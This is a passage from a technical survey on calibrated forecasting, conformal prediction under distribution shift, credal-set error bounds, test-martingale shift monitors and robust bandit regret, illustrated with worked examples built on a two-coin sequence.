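| 4 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 | Heads |
| 5 | 1.06 | −0.31 | 0.58 | Tails |
| 6 | 0.82 | −0.65 | 0.36 | Heads |
| 7 | 1.23 | −0.42 | 0.54 | Tails |
| 8 | 0.98 | −0.71 | 0.40 | Heads |

In round 4, for example, the earlier misses are −1/2 for each of the two forecasts of 0.50 and +1 for the forecast of 0. So for p up to 1/2, S(p) = −(1/2 + p) + (1 − p) = 1/2 − 2p, which is zero at p = 0.25.

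The next two forecasts are 0.53 and 0.43. The opponent still picks whichever outcome is further from the forecast, but the forecasts are approaching 1/2 from both sides, and half of the outcomes are heads. Vovk and colleagues point out that an observer who can measure forecasts only to finite precision will not detect any miscalibration.

An agent that bet at even odds on whichever side the forecast favoured, however slightly, would still lose every time. If its stake instead shrank to zero as the forecast approached 1/2, it would lose less and less.

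### A smoother measure

The ℓ1 error is too sensitive for deterministic forecasts like these. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, give the example of a forecast of 1/2 on every flip of a sequence that is half heads. Its error is zero. If tiny changes make all the forecasts different, each flip is judged alone and the error jumps to about T/2. The *smooth calibration error* avoids this by taking the largest value of

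Σ f(pₜ)(xₜ − pₜ)

over all functions f with values between −1 and 1 that never change by more than p does. Nearby forecasts therefore get nearly the same weight, and their errors can cancel.

Defensive forecasting keeps this error to about √T. To see why, let Q be the sum, over all pairs of rounds, of the product of the two misses and the closeness of the two forecasts. A new round adds 2S(p)(x − p) + (x − p)² to Q. Forecaster chooses p so that the first term is never positive, and the second is at most 1, so Q is at most T after T rounds. Any smooth weighting of the misses therefore totals at most a constant times √T.

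With help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra, Ji and Gu proved that no forecaster can guarantee an error of smaller order than √T. Their proof uses an opponent who raises the chance of heads when heads have exceeded the forecasts so far and lowers it when they have fallen short. This forces the forecaster to make larger adjustments to cancel earlier errors, whereas slight ones would be enough against a fair coin. If the total gap between heads and forecasts reaches √T/3, the opponent repeats one outcome until the end, so the gap can never shrink.

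Vovk and colleagues tested a version of defensive forecasting on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. During the random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule. When the zeros began, its forecasts fell towards 0 fairly quickly. When the ones began, they rose but paused around 1/2, which would have been the right forecast if the random bits had returned. Laplace's rule would give about 1/4 when the ones began and would reach 1/2 only by the end.

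### How small can the ℓ1 error be?

The best possible order of the ℓ1 error is still unknown when forecasts are randomised and nothing is assumed about the outcomes. Even tosses of a fair coin force an error of about √T. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues proved in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) that some opponents force an error of at least order T^0.54389, and that a forecaster can do slightly better than T^(2/3), which had been the best known rate since 1998.

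Their improvement comes from deliberate errors that cancel old ones. Suppose heads have been too frequent after forecasts of 0.60, and the next flip has a 0.50 chance of heads. Forecasting 0.60 is wrong for this flip, but on average it reduces the surplus of heads by 0.10. The forecaster doesn't know the chance, but a minimax argument shows that if a forecaster who always knew it could succeed against every opponent, some randomised forecaster could do about as well without knowing it. The argument does not provide a practical method.

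Zhang found the first polynomial-time algorithm whose calibration error grows more slowly than T^(2/3), but its T^(7/2) steps would be far too many for a million flips. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit exponent, 0.662942. If the constants were equal, the error would fall to half that of a T^(2/3) method only after about 2²⁶⁸ flips. The result matters for the theory, but it gives an agent no reason to abandon the simpler methods.

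### Fewer changes, smaller errors

These rates allow for the worst possible opponent. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, describe a method that does better when the environment changes less. If qₜ is the chance of heads at flip t, they measure change in two ways:

- C is the smallest possible value of Σ|qₜ − q| for a fixed number q. The best q is the median of the chances.
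- W is the number of stretches with a constant chance, or one more than the number of changes.

Up to logarithmic factors, their forecaster has an ℓ1 error of at most

min(√T + (TC)^(1/3), √(WT)),

without knowing C or W in advance. It guesses C, multiplies its guess by eight when the error grows too large, and restarts when a test indicates that the chances have changed.

On the two-coin sequence, each coin is used for about half the flips, so C is about T/6. Over about the first million flips, the coins swap 37 times, so W is 38. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so it can be used to compare rates but not to predict actual errors.

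| Bound | Value at T = 2²⁰ | Value at T = 2³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| √T, the best for a single coin | 1,000 | 33,000 |
| √(WT) | 6,300 | 250,000 |
| √T + (TC)^(1/3) | 6,700 | 610,000 |
| T^(2/3) | 10,300 | 1,050,000 |

At a million flips, the omitted logarithmic factors could outweigh the differences. In longer records √(WT) is clearly smaller, because W grows only like 2 log₂ T. As a share of all flips, √(WT) falls from 0.6% to 0.02% between the two columns. Frequencies that never settle are therefore not a serious obstacle to calibration if the underlying chances change rarely.

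If the coins alternate at every flip, the overall frequency converges to 1/2, but W equals T and C is still T/6. The bound then grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), although always forecasting 1/2 would give an error of only about √T. So C and W can overstate the difficulty.

Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration*, independently reached similar bounds with a grid that adapts to the data. The grid starts as one interval from 0 to 1. An interval of width w splits in half after about 1/w² uses, up to a logarithmic factor, because by then its rounding error matters more than the error from chance. The two teams initially had different bounds, but after seeing each other's work they found that either method could achieve both bounds.

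Their method also provides *multicalibration*, calibration within each of many groups of flips at once. If "odd-numbered" is one of the groups, a constant forecast of 1/2 is no longer calibrated on the alternating coins, because only a third of the odd-numbered flips are heads. An agent can still easily handle chances that change at every flip if it has information that predicts the changes and the groups reflect that information.

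The worst-case error grows faster when there are more than two possible outcomes. For n outcomes it is about T^(n/(n+1)), or T^(6/7) for a six-sided die. A follow-up paper, *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026), improves on this when the chances vary in only a few directions. If the rolls alternate between two loaded dice, for example, all the chances lie on one line, and the error returns to the two-outcome rate of T^(2/3), with an extra factor of n^(1/3).

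### Acting on calibrated forecasts

An agent can use a forecast p by choosing the action that would be best if the chance of heads were p. Calibration then limits its *swap regret*, which is the most it could have gained by replacing each of its actions, wherever it used that action, with another. If u(a, x) is the payoff of action a on outcome x, this is

Σₐ max_b Σ [u(b, xₜ) − u(a, xₜ)],

where the inner sum covers the flips on which the agent chose a.

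Consider the flips with forecast p, and let f be the frequency of heads among them. The agent's action would have been the best one if f had equalled p. Suppose that switching from one action to another never changes the difference between the payoffs on heads and tails by more than R. Then the agent could have gained at most R|f − p| per flip by switching. Adding this up over all forecasts gives

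swap regret ≤ R × Cal.

If the only actions are buying a heads ticket for 0.47 or doing nothing, R is 1. An agent with a calibration error of 6,300 over a million flips could then have gained at most 0.0063 per flip by a swap.

Some payoffs allow better rates. If the agent's loss is the squared error of its forecast, its swap regret for replacing forecasts is exactly Σₚ n(p)(f − p)², where n(p) is the number of flips with forecast p. Liu and colleagues bound this ℓ2 calibration error by min((1 + C)^(1/3), W), again up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, this bound is 38 for a million flips of the two-coin sequence, compared with 102 for the general rate of T^(1/3).

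When players in a repeated game act on calibrated forecasts of each other's moves, their low swap regret leads them toward a *correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of play in which no player could gain by systematically swapping one action for another.

These guarantees are limited because they compare the agent only with others that see the same forecasts. When a 1/3 coin and a 2/3 coin strictly alternate, an agent that always forecasts 1/2 is calibrated. It buys a ticket for 0.47 every time and earns 0.03 per flip on average. An agent that forecasts 1/3 and 2/3 in turn is also calibrated, but it buys only when the 2/3 coin is in use and earns 0.098 per flip on average. Both agents have almost no swap regret. The constant forecast is calibrated even though it gives no information about which coin comes next.

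The guarantee is even less informative if the test only checks whether the forecasts add up to the number of heads. Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasting then repeats the previous outcome as its next forecast. The two totals never differ by more than 1, but every forecast is 0 or 1.

One remedy is to require good performance against a set of experts as well. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2009) shows that a single defensive forecaster can compete with N experts under both log loss and squared error. Its total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most ln(2N) under log loss and half that under squared error. If the experts were six Bayesian agents with different priors about change, the excess would be at most 2.5 nats under log loss and 1.24 under squared error. Perdomo and Recht also add together the tests for different goals, so that one forecaster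 can be smoothly calibrated and compete with a class of predictors. The forecasts will be informative only if at least one of the experts or predictors is.

### Calibration for intervals

Gupta and Ramdas extend calibration to narrow interval forecasts, which need no randomness. Their forecaster uses the same grid as Foster's method, but where Foster's method would choose at random between two neighbouring values, theirs announces the interval between them. The flip is then added to the upper value's record if it lands heads and to the lower value's record if it lands tails. Heads have been too rare after the upper value and too frequent after the lower one, so either outcome corrects an error.

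With intervals of width 0.1, the average calibration error after T flips is at most 0.05 + 10/T for every sequence of outcomes. With randomised point forecasts, the excess over the 0.05 tolerance can shrink no faster than about 1/√T in the worst case. But the interval scoring is lenient, because it always uses the end of the interval closer to the outcome. The width is also fixed in advance, so it does not reflect how much the forecaster knows.

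*Imprecise calibration* allows intervals of any width. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines it by the condition

Σ lower forecasts ≤ number of heads ≤ Σ upper forecasts.

In the long run, apart from chance errors, the interval from 1/3 to 2/3 passes on the two-coin sequence. So does the interval from 4/9 to 1/2, although it would fail on the flips of either coin alone. The interval from 0 to 1 passes on every sequence. Testing separate groups of flips exposes intervals that are too narrow, but another standard, such as a scoring rule, is needed to penalise intervals that are too wide.

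*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) applies calibration to rules for updating credal sets. It tests a rule against the distributions in the agent's initial set, not against arbitrary outcomes. A rule is calibrated if the probabilities it produces agree with those distributions' probabilities conditional on the rule having produced them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) calls a calibrated rule *sharply calibrated* if no other calibrated rule gives narrower sets. It proves that every such rule sorts the possible observations into groups and then conditions each distribution on the group containing the actual observation.

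The groups can be coarse. In the example of dilation, hearing whether the hidden flip matched the sealed coin widened the agent's probability for heads from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. If the agent puts "match" and "no match" in the same group, it ignores the referee's report and keeps its probability of exactly 1/2, which is calibrated whichever side of the sealed coin is up.

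## What guarantees survive when deployment data differ from training data?

A forecaster that sees every outcome can keep correcting itself, but many predictors learn from one body of data and are then used on another, as when a hospital buys a diagnostic model trained on patients elsewhere. If the new distribution lies in a known credal set, the predictor's error rate has an upper bound. If the true answers arrive later, a simple rule keeps the share of misses near a chosen level on every sequence. A monitor can also raise an alarm when the data change, while limiting the probability that it ever raises a false one.

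### Error bounds over a credal set

A classifier h gives each input a label. Its *risk* L_P(h) is the probability that the label is wrong when inputs and true labels come from the distribution P. Suppose an agent has a finite list H of classifiers, one of which is never wrong under P, and picks one that makes no mistakes on n independent examples from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of its choice is at most

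(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n.

A classifier with risk above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The probability that at least one such classifier on the list does so is therefore at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With 100 classifiers, 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.076.

This classical result holds for every P, but only if the agent uses the classifier on data from the same P. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) extends it to an agent with several training sets, each from its own distribution, such as the records of several hospitals. The agent first turns the training sets into a credal set. The simplest way is to fit a distribution to each training set and include all mixtures of the fitted distributions. A more cautious way is to put a linear-vacuous set around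 each fitted distribution before taking mixtures.

The *diameter* η of the credal set is the largest difference between the probabilities that any two members give to the same event. If the agent learns from P and deploys the classifier on Q, and both are in the set, then with probability at least 1 − δ

L_Q(h) ≤ ε* + η,

where ε* is no larger than the classical bound. The reason is that "the classifier is wrong" is an event, so its probabilities under P and Q differ by at most η.

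The term ε* improves on the classical bound by counting only the classifiers that are bad under at least one of the credal set's extreme distributions. The improvement is small. In a simulation by Caprio and colleagues with 10 examples, 86 of the 100 classifiers still count, and the bound falls from 0.760 to 0.745. With 100 examples, it falls from 0.0760 to 0.0756. The credal set's main benefit is that the guarantee carries over to Q.

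The bound loosens as η grows, and a large η can make it useless. One simulation uses three normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of −5, 0 and 5. They barely overlap, so η is almost exactly 1. In a second simulation the means are −0.1, 0 and 0.1, η is 0.08, and the bound on L_Q(h) with 100 examples is about 0.16.

A version of the theorem drops the assumption that some classifier is perfect:

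L_Q(h) ≤ L_P(h*) + √(2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/n) + η,

where h* is the best classifier for P. Suppose an agent sees 10,000 flips of the 1/3 coin and learns to predict tails every time, which is wrong a third of the time. For the credal set from 1/3 to 2/3, η is 1/3. With δ = 0.05, the bound for the 2/3 coin is 0.33 + 0.03 + 0.33, or about 0.70. The agent's actual error rate on that coin is 0.67, so the bound is nearly exact here.

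The guarantee no longer holds if the deployment distribution Q is outside the set. On a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads, the same agent is wrong 90% of the time. The bound can be extended to this case by adding the distance from Q to the nearest member of the set, which is 0.23 here, but the agent would have to know that distance. Caprio and colleagues list their assumption that the set contains the true distribution as a limitation, and leave how to guarantee this to future work.

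Predictors that output credal sets do not reliably detect such a shift either. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) reports a test on increasingly corrupted images of blood cells. Accuracy fell significantly, but the sets from existing methods widened only slightly.

Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, split η into a part due to changing inputs and a part due to disagreement about labels. η is at least as large as the larger part and at most the sum of the two. If the patients of two hospitals differ by 0.3, and two radiologists disagree on at most 10% of the scans at either hospital, η is between 0.3 and 0.4. The two parts also interact, so a modest change in the patients can do a lot of damage if it brings in many scans of the kind the radiologists disagree on.

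When only the labellers differ, η is the highest rate of disagreement between any two of them, and the agent can measure it. With ten labellers, about 375 examples are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. More data of the same kind will not reduce η. Venkatesh and colleagues prove that in the worst case no learning method can guarantee an excess risk below η/2, because wherever two labellers disagree, any answer contradicts one of them.

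### Training for the worst case

An agent can also take the credal set into account while it learns. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) chooses the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk over a set U of distributions:

minimise over h the maximum of L_Q(h) over all Q in U.

This is the maximin rule applied to losses. U is usually a ball around the training data, and its contents depend on how one measures distance. A Kullback–Leibler ball contains only reweightings of the examples in the data. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into another, so a Wasserstein ball also contains distributions that put probability on inputs absent from the data. Other sets fix only the mean and covariance. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) studies sets built from several simpler ones.

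The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes a simple bound for Wasserstein balls. If moving an example by one unit never changes the loss by more than K, the worst expected loss in a ball of radius r is at most the expected loss on the training data plus rK. With a training loss of 0.20, K = 2 and r = 0.05, the bound is 0.30.

The radius r is hard to choose. If it is too small, the ball excludes the real shift, and if it is too large, the predictor guards against distributions that will never occur. Venkatesh and colleagues avoid this choice by considering only mixtures of plausible combinations of inputs and labellers. Risk is linear in the distribution, so the worst case is always at one of the original combinations. With three hospitals and four labellers, the agent needs to check only 12 combinations. The difficulty is then making the list of combinations, which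 must cover everything the predictor might encounter.

Minimising the worst case also discards information about the other cases. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) keeps the whole range of expected losses over the credal set instead of optimising only the lowest or highest value.

### Coverage on every sequence

If the agent later learns the true answers, it can do without a list of possible shifts. In *conformal prediction*, it outputs a set of possible answers that should contain the true one with a chosen probability 1 − α:

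1. Set aside some examples that the model did not learn from.
2. Give each a score for how badly the model did, such as the distance between the predicted and the true value.
3. Find a threshold that a share 1 − α of these scores do not exceed.
4. For a new input, include every answer whose score would be at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are 99 such scores and the threshold is the 90th smallest. If the old and new examples are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the set contains the true answer with probability 0.90. This holds even for a bad model, although its sets will be large.

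A shift breaks exchangeability. If the errors have a normal distribution and their standard deviation doubles after deployment, coverage falls from 90% to 59%. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a correction that needs no model of the shift. The agent replaces the fixed α with a level αₜ, which it updates after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

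where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is a fixed step size. A lower level means a wider set. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so one miss balances nine hits. If the level falls below 0 the set includes every answer, and if it rises above 1 the set is empty.

The long-run miss rate follows from three steps:

1. The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Below 0 the set includes everything, so the next step is a hit and the level rises. Above 1 the set is empty, so the next step is a miss and the level falls. A single step moves it by less than γ.
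2. Adding up the updates over T steps gives αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(αT − number of misses), with t = T on the left.
3. The left side is never larger in size than max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ. Dividing by γT gives

|misses/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

If α and α₁ are both 0.1 and γ is 0.005, the miss rate after 10,000 steps is within 0.018 of the target. The proof uses no probabilities, so the bound holds for every sequence, including those whose frequencies never settle.

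Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using a standard financial model that they refitted to about five years of prices. They show four stocks for which a fixed α clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility the fixed method failed to cover during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage over 500-day windows stayed as close to 90% as it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss.

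### When coverage means little

An agent can meet the same guarantee without looking at the data by outputting the set of all answers nine times, then the empty set once, and repeating. Its miss rate is exactly 10%, but its sets are useless. Forecasts can similarly be calibrated but uninformative.

The adaptive rule behaves like this too if γ is too large. With α = 0.1, α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 10, a hit raises the level to 1.1, which makes the next set empty. The empty set misses, which lowers the level to −7.9, and the next eight sets include everything. If the set at level 0.1 misses instead, the next nine include everything. Either way, there is one miss in every ten steps, and only one set in ten depends on the data. Yet the bound on the miss rate is tighter for γ = 10 than for γ = 0.005. A good coverage bound is therefore a reason to prefer a method only if its sets are also reasonably small.

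Low regret does not guarantee the intended coverage either, as a simple example shows. If every error has size 1, an agent that uses an interval of radius 1 + 1/√t loses little compared with the ideal radius of 1, but it never misses, so its miss rate is 0 instead of α. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) examines whether low regret is enough for coverage. It also considers coverage within groups, which matters because an overall rate of 90% can conceal much lower coverage for a minority.

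The step size γ is hard to choose in advance because a small value makes the method slow to adapt to a shift and a large one makes the sets unstable. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) introduced DtACI, which runs several step sizes and gives more weight to those that have done well recently.

Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, remove the step size by using a betting strategy. An imaginary Sceptic starts with a capital W of 1 and bets that the miss rate differs from α. Before step t, Sceptic estimates the miss rate as λ = (misses so far + 1/2)/t. The agent then extends its interval on each side of the point prediction by

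W(λ − α)/(α(1 − α)),

with an empty set if this is negative. A miss multiplies W by λ/α, and a hit multiplies it by (1 − λ)/(1 − α). If misses stayed too frequent, W would grow exponentially and the interval would soon be wide enough to stop them. The proof needs only the assumption that the model's errors grow no faster than some power of t.

The researchers compared this method, UP-OCP, with others on American Express share prices from 2008 to 2018, with a coverage target of 95%. The others included KT, an earlier betting method, and SF-OGD, which had an unfair advantage because the researchers chose its step size with hindsight.

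| Method | Coverage | Longest run of misses | Average width | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP-OCP | 93.2% | 4 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| KT | 92.0% | 15 | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| DtACI | 95.6% | 6 | infinite | 12.6 |
| SF-OGD | 94.8% | 3 | 16.4 | 13.8 |

DtACI comes close to the target coverage partly because it produces infinite intervals at least a tenth of the time. UP-OCP has the narrowest intervals on average, but it also falls short of the target, so the table alone is not a fair comparison. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 50 different targets, and UP-OCP had the smallest average width at any given level of coverage.

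Another remedy changes what the guarantee measures. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, add up the gaps between the true coverage probability and 1 − α over T steps. The agent that alternates between predicting every outcome and predicting none does badly by this measure, with an average gap of 0.18 for α = 0.1. Their method, DriftOCP, works in rounds, each three times as long as the last, and re-estimates its threshold after each round from that round's data. If the number of misses in some recent stretch is too far from what α implies, it returns to short rounds so that new data soon replace the old estimate. If the scores are independent and their distribution changes N times, the total gap is at most about √((N + 1)T), ignoring constants and logarithms, and no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

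This bound has the same form as the √(WT) bound on calibration error, so with the two-coin sequence's schedule, the average gap over the first million steps is again about 0.6 percentage points. The stronger guarantee assumes independence, which an adversary could violate.

All these methods also need feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) achieves long-run coverage of at least 1 − α even when the agent sees the true answer only if its prediction set contained it. When labels arrive months late or never, the agent needs a warning that does not depend on them.

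### Betting that nothing has changed

A monitor can test the hypothesis that the data have not changed by betting against it. It scores each new input, for example by the model's confidence, and calculates a *conformal p-value*, the share of scores so far that are at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the scores shift upwards, small p-values become more common.

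Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets that multiply the monitor's capital by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 to bet on small p-values, 1 to bet on large ones and 0 to sit out. The average of this factor is 1 if p is uniform, so the bet is fair when nothing has changed. The resulting capital is a *conformal test martingale*. By Ville's inequality, a monitor that starts with 1 and raises an alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

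The capital is also an *e-process*, a non-negative quantity whose expected value, if the hypothesis is true, is at most 1 whenever the observer stops. Checking it every day therefore does not weaken the guarantee. By contrast, someone who ran a fresh 1% significance test on new data every day for a year would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm.

Suppose the monitor knows the old distribution of scores exactly, and after a shift all p-values lie between 0 and 0.2. The monitor always bets on small p-values, so each observation multiplies its capital by 1.5 − p. After the shift, this factor averages about 1.4, and the logarithm of the capital grows by 0.336 per observation on average. The capital reaches 100 times its starting value after ln 100/0.336, or about 14, observations.

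A late shift takes much longer to detect. Before the shift, the logarithm of the monitor's capital falls by about 0.045 per observation, because the losses from a fair bet outweigh the gains on a logarithmic scale. After 4,000 observations, the capital must grow by a factor of e¹⁸¹ to return to its starting value, which takes more than 500 observations after the shift.

The monitor can avoid this by dividing its initial capital among many bettors, one for each possible starting time. If bettor t receives 1/(t(t + 1)) and holds it in cash until step t, the shares add up to 1 and the false-alarm guarantee still holds. The shares act like a prior over the time of change in a Bayesian change-point model. The bettor that starts just after the shift has lost nothing on earlier data, so its winnings only need to offset its small initial share.

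| Observations before the shift | Typical delay, one bettor | Typical delay, a new bettor at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 149 | 55 |
| 4,000 | 553 | 64 |

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) refines this idea for deployed models. The method compares new scores with a fixed reference set, because if new scores were added to the set, those that follow a shift would soon look normal. A finite reference set describes the old distribution only approximately, so the method makes a small deduction from the return on every bet to cover the error. With 1,000 reference scores and 99% confidence in the set, the deduction can hide a shift that moves the average p-value by less than about 0.05. If the alarm level is again 100, the total probability of a false alarm is just under 2%.

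The monitor detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier conformal test martingales when 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations came first. The tests used simulated data and ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions.

### Delay against false alarms

In the worked example, lowering the permitted false-alarm probability from 1% to 0.1% means waiting for the capital to reach 1,000, which delays the alarm by only about seven observations. Not knowing when the shift will come adds a longer delay. Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove that if the probability of ever raising a false alarm is capped at a fixed level, the detection delay must grow at least in proportion to ln t₀, where t₀ is the number of observations before the shift.

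Many older methods avoid this growth with a weaker guarantee, which only sets a minimum for the average wait until a false alarm. For example, if a monitor gives every new bettor a full unit of capital and raises an alarm when the total reaches 10,000, the expected wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 observations. In the worked example, the delay is at most about 28 observations however late the shift comes, but over an unlimited period a false alarm is almost certain. The weaker guarantee seems better when an alarm only prompts a quick check, and the stricter one seems better when an alarm takes a system out of service.

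The balance also depends on the model. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies a conformal test martingale to classifiers that screen for unsafe content. With the same setting for all classifiers, the test detected every shift for those based on encoders (language models built to analyse text). For some based on decoders (language models built to generate text), it detected only 57–77% of shifts, because their scores vary widely even without a shift. A different setting would detect more of these shifts, but more slowly.

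Some shifts in the data should not raise an alarm. Prinster and colleagues describe a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An influx of young adults is harmless, because the model has seen many such patients and their risk is low, but a much older population or a new strain that is severe in children makes the predictions unreliable. WATCH reweights its p-values to allow for mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm if the predictions still fit badly. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the likely cause is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, as with the new strain. Detecting such a change requires labels, because the inputs may look the same as before.

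In an environment that never settles, the monitor has to restart after each alarm. Suppose it is given the probabilities of both coins in the two-coin sequence and starts at flip 2¹⁹, when a run of 262,144 flips of the 1/3 coin begins. Its bettors double their capital on heads and halve it on tails. The alarm typically comes about 128 flips after the switch to the 2/3 coin, whose run also lasts 262,144 flips. To keep the total probability of false alarms below 1% for ever, the monitor can start with a 0.5% limit on the probability of a false alarm and halve that limit after every alarm. Each halving adds only about three flips to the delay, while the runs double in length with every cycle.

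## What can an agent that acts guarantee about its reward?

An agent with only a few actions can earn almost as much as the best single action would have earned, on any sequence of rewards. With very many actions, or in an environment that responds to its behaviour, it may be able to guarantee only the best reward it could have secured in the worst case. That weaker guarantee requires that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is a true partial description of the environment and that mistakes are reversible.

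### Seeing only the results of one's own choices

A forecaster sees the outcome whatever it predicted, so it can work out afterwards how any other forecast would have done, but an agent that acts sees only what followed from the action it took.

An agent chooses between two slot machines. Machine A flips the coins of the two-coin sequence and pays 1 on heads, and machine B pays 1 with a constant probability of 0.4. While A is using the 1/3 coin, B is the better choice, but an agent that plays B cannot see when A changes coins. It has to return to A to check, and each check before the change earns 0.067 less on average than playing B.

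This is a *bandit problem*, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, and the available actions are its *arms*. In the simplest version, the *stochastic* bandit, each arm has a fixed reward distribution. Regret over N rounds is then N times the mean reward of the best arm, minus the agent's expected total reward.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, reviews the standard method for this version, the *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the agent always plays the arm with the highest score

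average reward so far + 2√(ln N / t),

where t is the number of times it has played that arm. In a game of a million rounds, the second term is 0.074 after 10,000 plays. An arm with a high score either really is good, so that playing it costs little, or is overrated, so that playing it soon lowers its score. With K arms, regret is at most 8√(KN ln N) + 3K. For two arms and a million rounds this is about 42,000, or 0.042 per round, and no agent can guarantee regret of smaller order than √(KN).

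### The best fixed arm in hindsight

Machine A breaks the assumption behind UCB, because its chance of paying keeps changing. The usual way to handle arbitrary changes is to change the benchmark. If rₜ(x) is what arm x would have paid in round t, and xₜ is the arm the agent played, regret becomes

max over x of Σ rₜ(x) − Σ rₜ(xₜ).

The agent's regret is now the gap between its total reward and that of the single arm that turns out to have been best. The Exp3 algorithm keeps this regret to about √(KN) for K arms and N rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the sequence of rewards. It chooses arms at random, favouring those with higher estimated totals. Because it sees only the chosen arm's reward in each round, it divides that reward by the probability with which it chose the arm. A reward from an arm chosen with probability one tenth therefore counts ten times, which makes the estimates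 right on average.

Over the first 2²⁰ flips, machine A is the best fixed arm, with an average of 0.5, and Exp3's total is at most a few thousand below A's. An agent that knew A's schedule could average 0.533 by playing A during runs of the 2/3 coin and B otherwise.

The hindsight benchmark becomes too demanding when there are many policies (rules for choosing actions). Suppose each round is an episode of 20 steps with two possible actions at each step, so there are 2²⁰ plans. If each plan is an arm, the regret bound √(2²⁰N) is smaller than N only after about a million episodes, and the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 only after about 100 million. A better algorithm would not solve this, because if one plan gives a reward of 1 and every other plan gives 0, an agent has to try about half of them, on average, before it finds the right one.

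Environments with memory create a different difficulty, because the benchmark is what another arm would have earned in each round if everything before that round had stayed the same. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The opponent starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 per round, but its regret grows by 2 per round because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 5. An agent that always defects has no regret but earns only 1 per round after the first, so keeping regret low requires the worse policy.

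### Hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

Kosoy's thesis proposes a different benchmark for what it calls imprecise bandits, and later papers call *robust bandits*. Each hypothesis h gives every arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. At the start, an adversary picks one hypothesis, h\*, as the true one and does not reveal it. Each round then has four steps:

1. The agent picks an arm x.
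2. The adversary picks any distribution in h\*(x). Its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.
3. The agent sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution.
4. The agent receives r(x, y), where r is a reward function it knows.

The value of an arm is its lower prevision under the true hypothesis, and V\* is the highest such value:

V\* = max over x of min over P in h\*(x) of E_P[r(x, y)].

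Regret over T rounds is TV\* minus the agent's expected total reward. It therefore compares the agent with someone who knows the true hypothesis and uses maximin, but does not know what the adversary will do.

For the two machines, a hypothesis might be that A pays with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, which can change at every flip, and that B pays with a constant probability θ. The agent does not know θ. It can play B for as long as the data allow θ to be above 1/3, and otherwise switch to A. If θ were 0.2, a UCB-style margin for a million rounds would lead it to abandon B after about 780 plays, at a cost of about 100. With θ = 0.4 it stays with B for ever. Its regret is then zero, but it earns much less than it could:

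| Benchmark | Average reward over the first 2²⁰ flips |
|---|---|
| Knowing A's schedule | 0.533 |
| Best fixed machine in hindsight (A) | 0.500 |
| Best worst-case value (B) | 0.400 |

Exp3 is the better choice here. The arm with the best worst case earns at least V\* per round on average, so the best arm in hindsight does too. An agent that competes with the best arm in hindsight therefore meets the robust benchmark. Robust bandits become useful when there are too many arms for Exp3.

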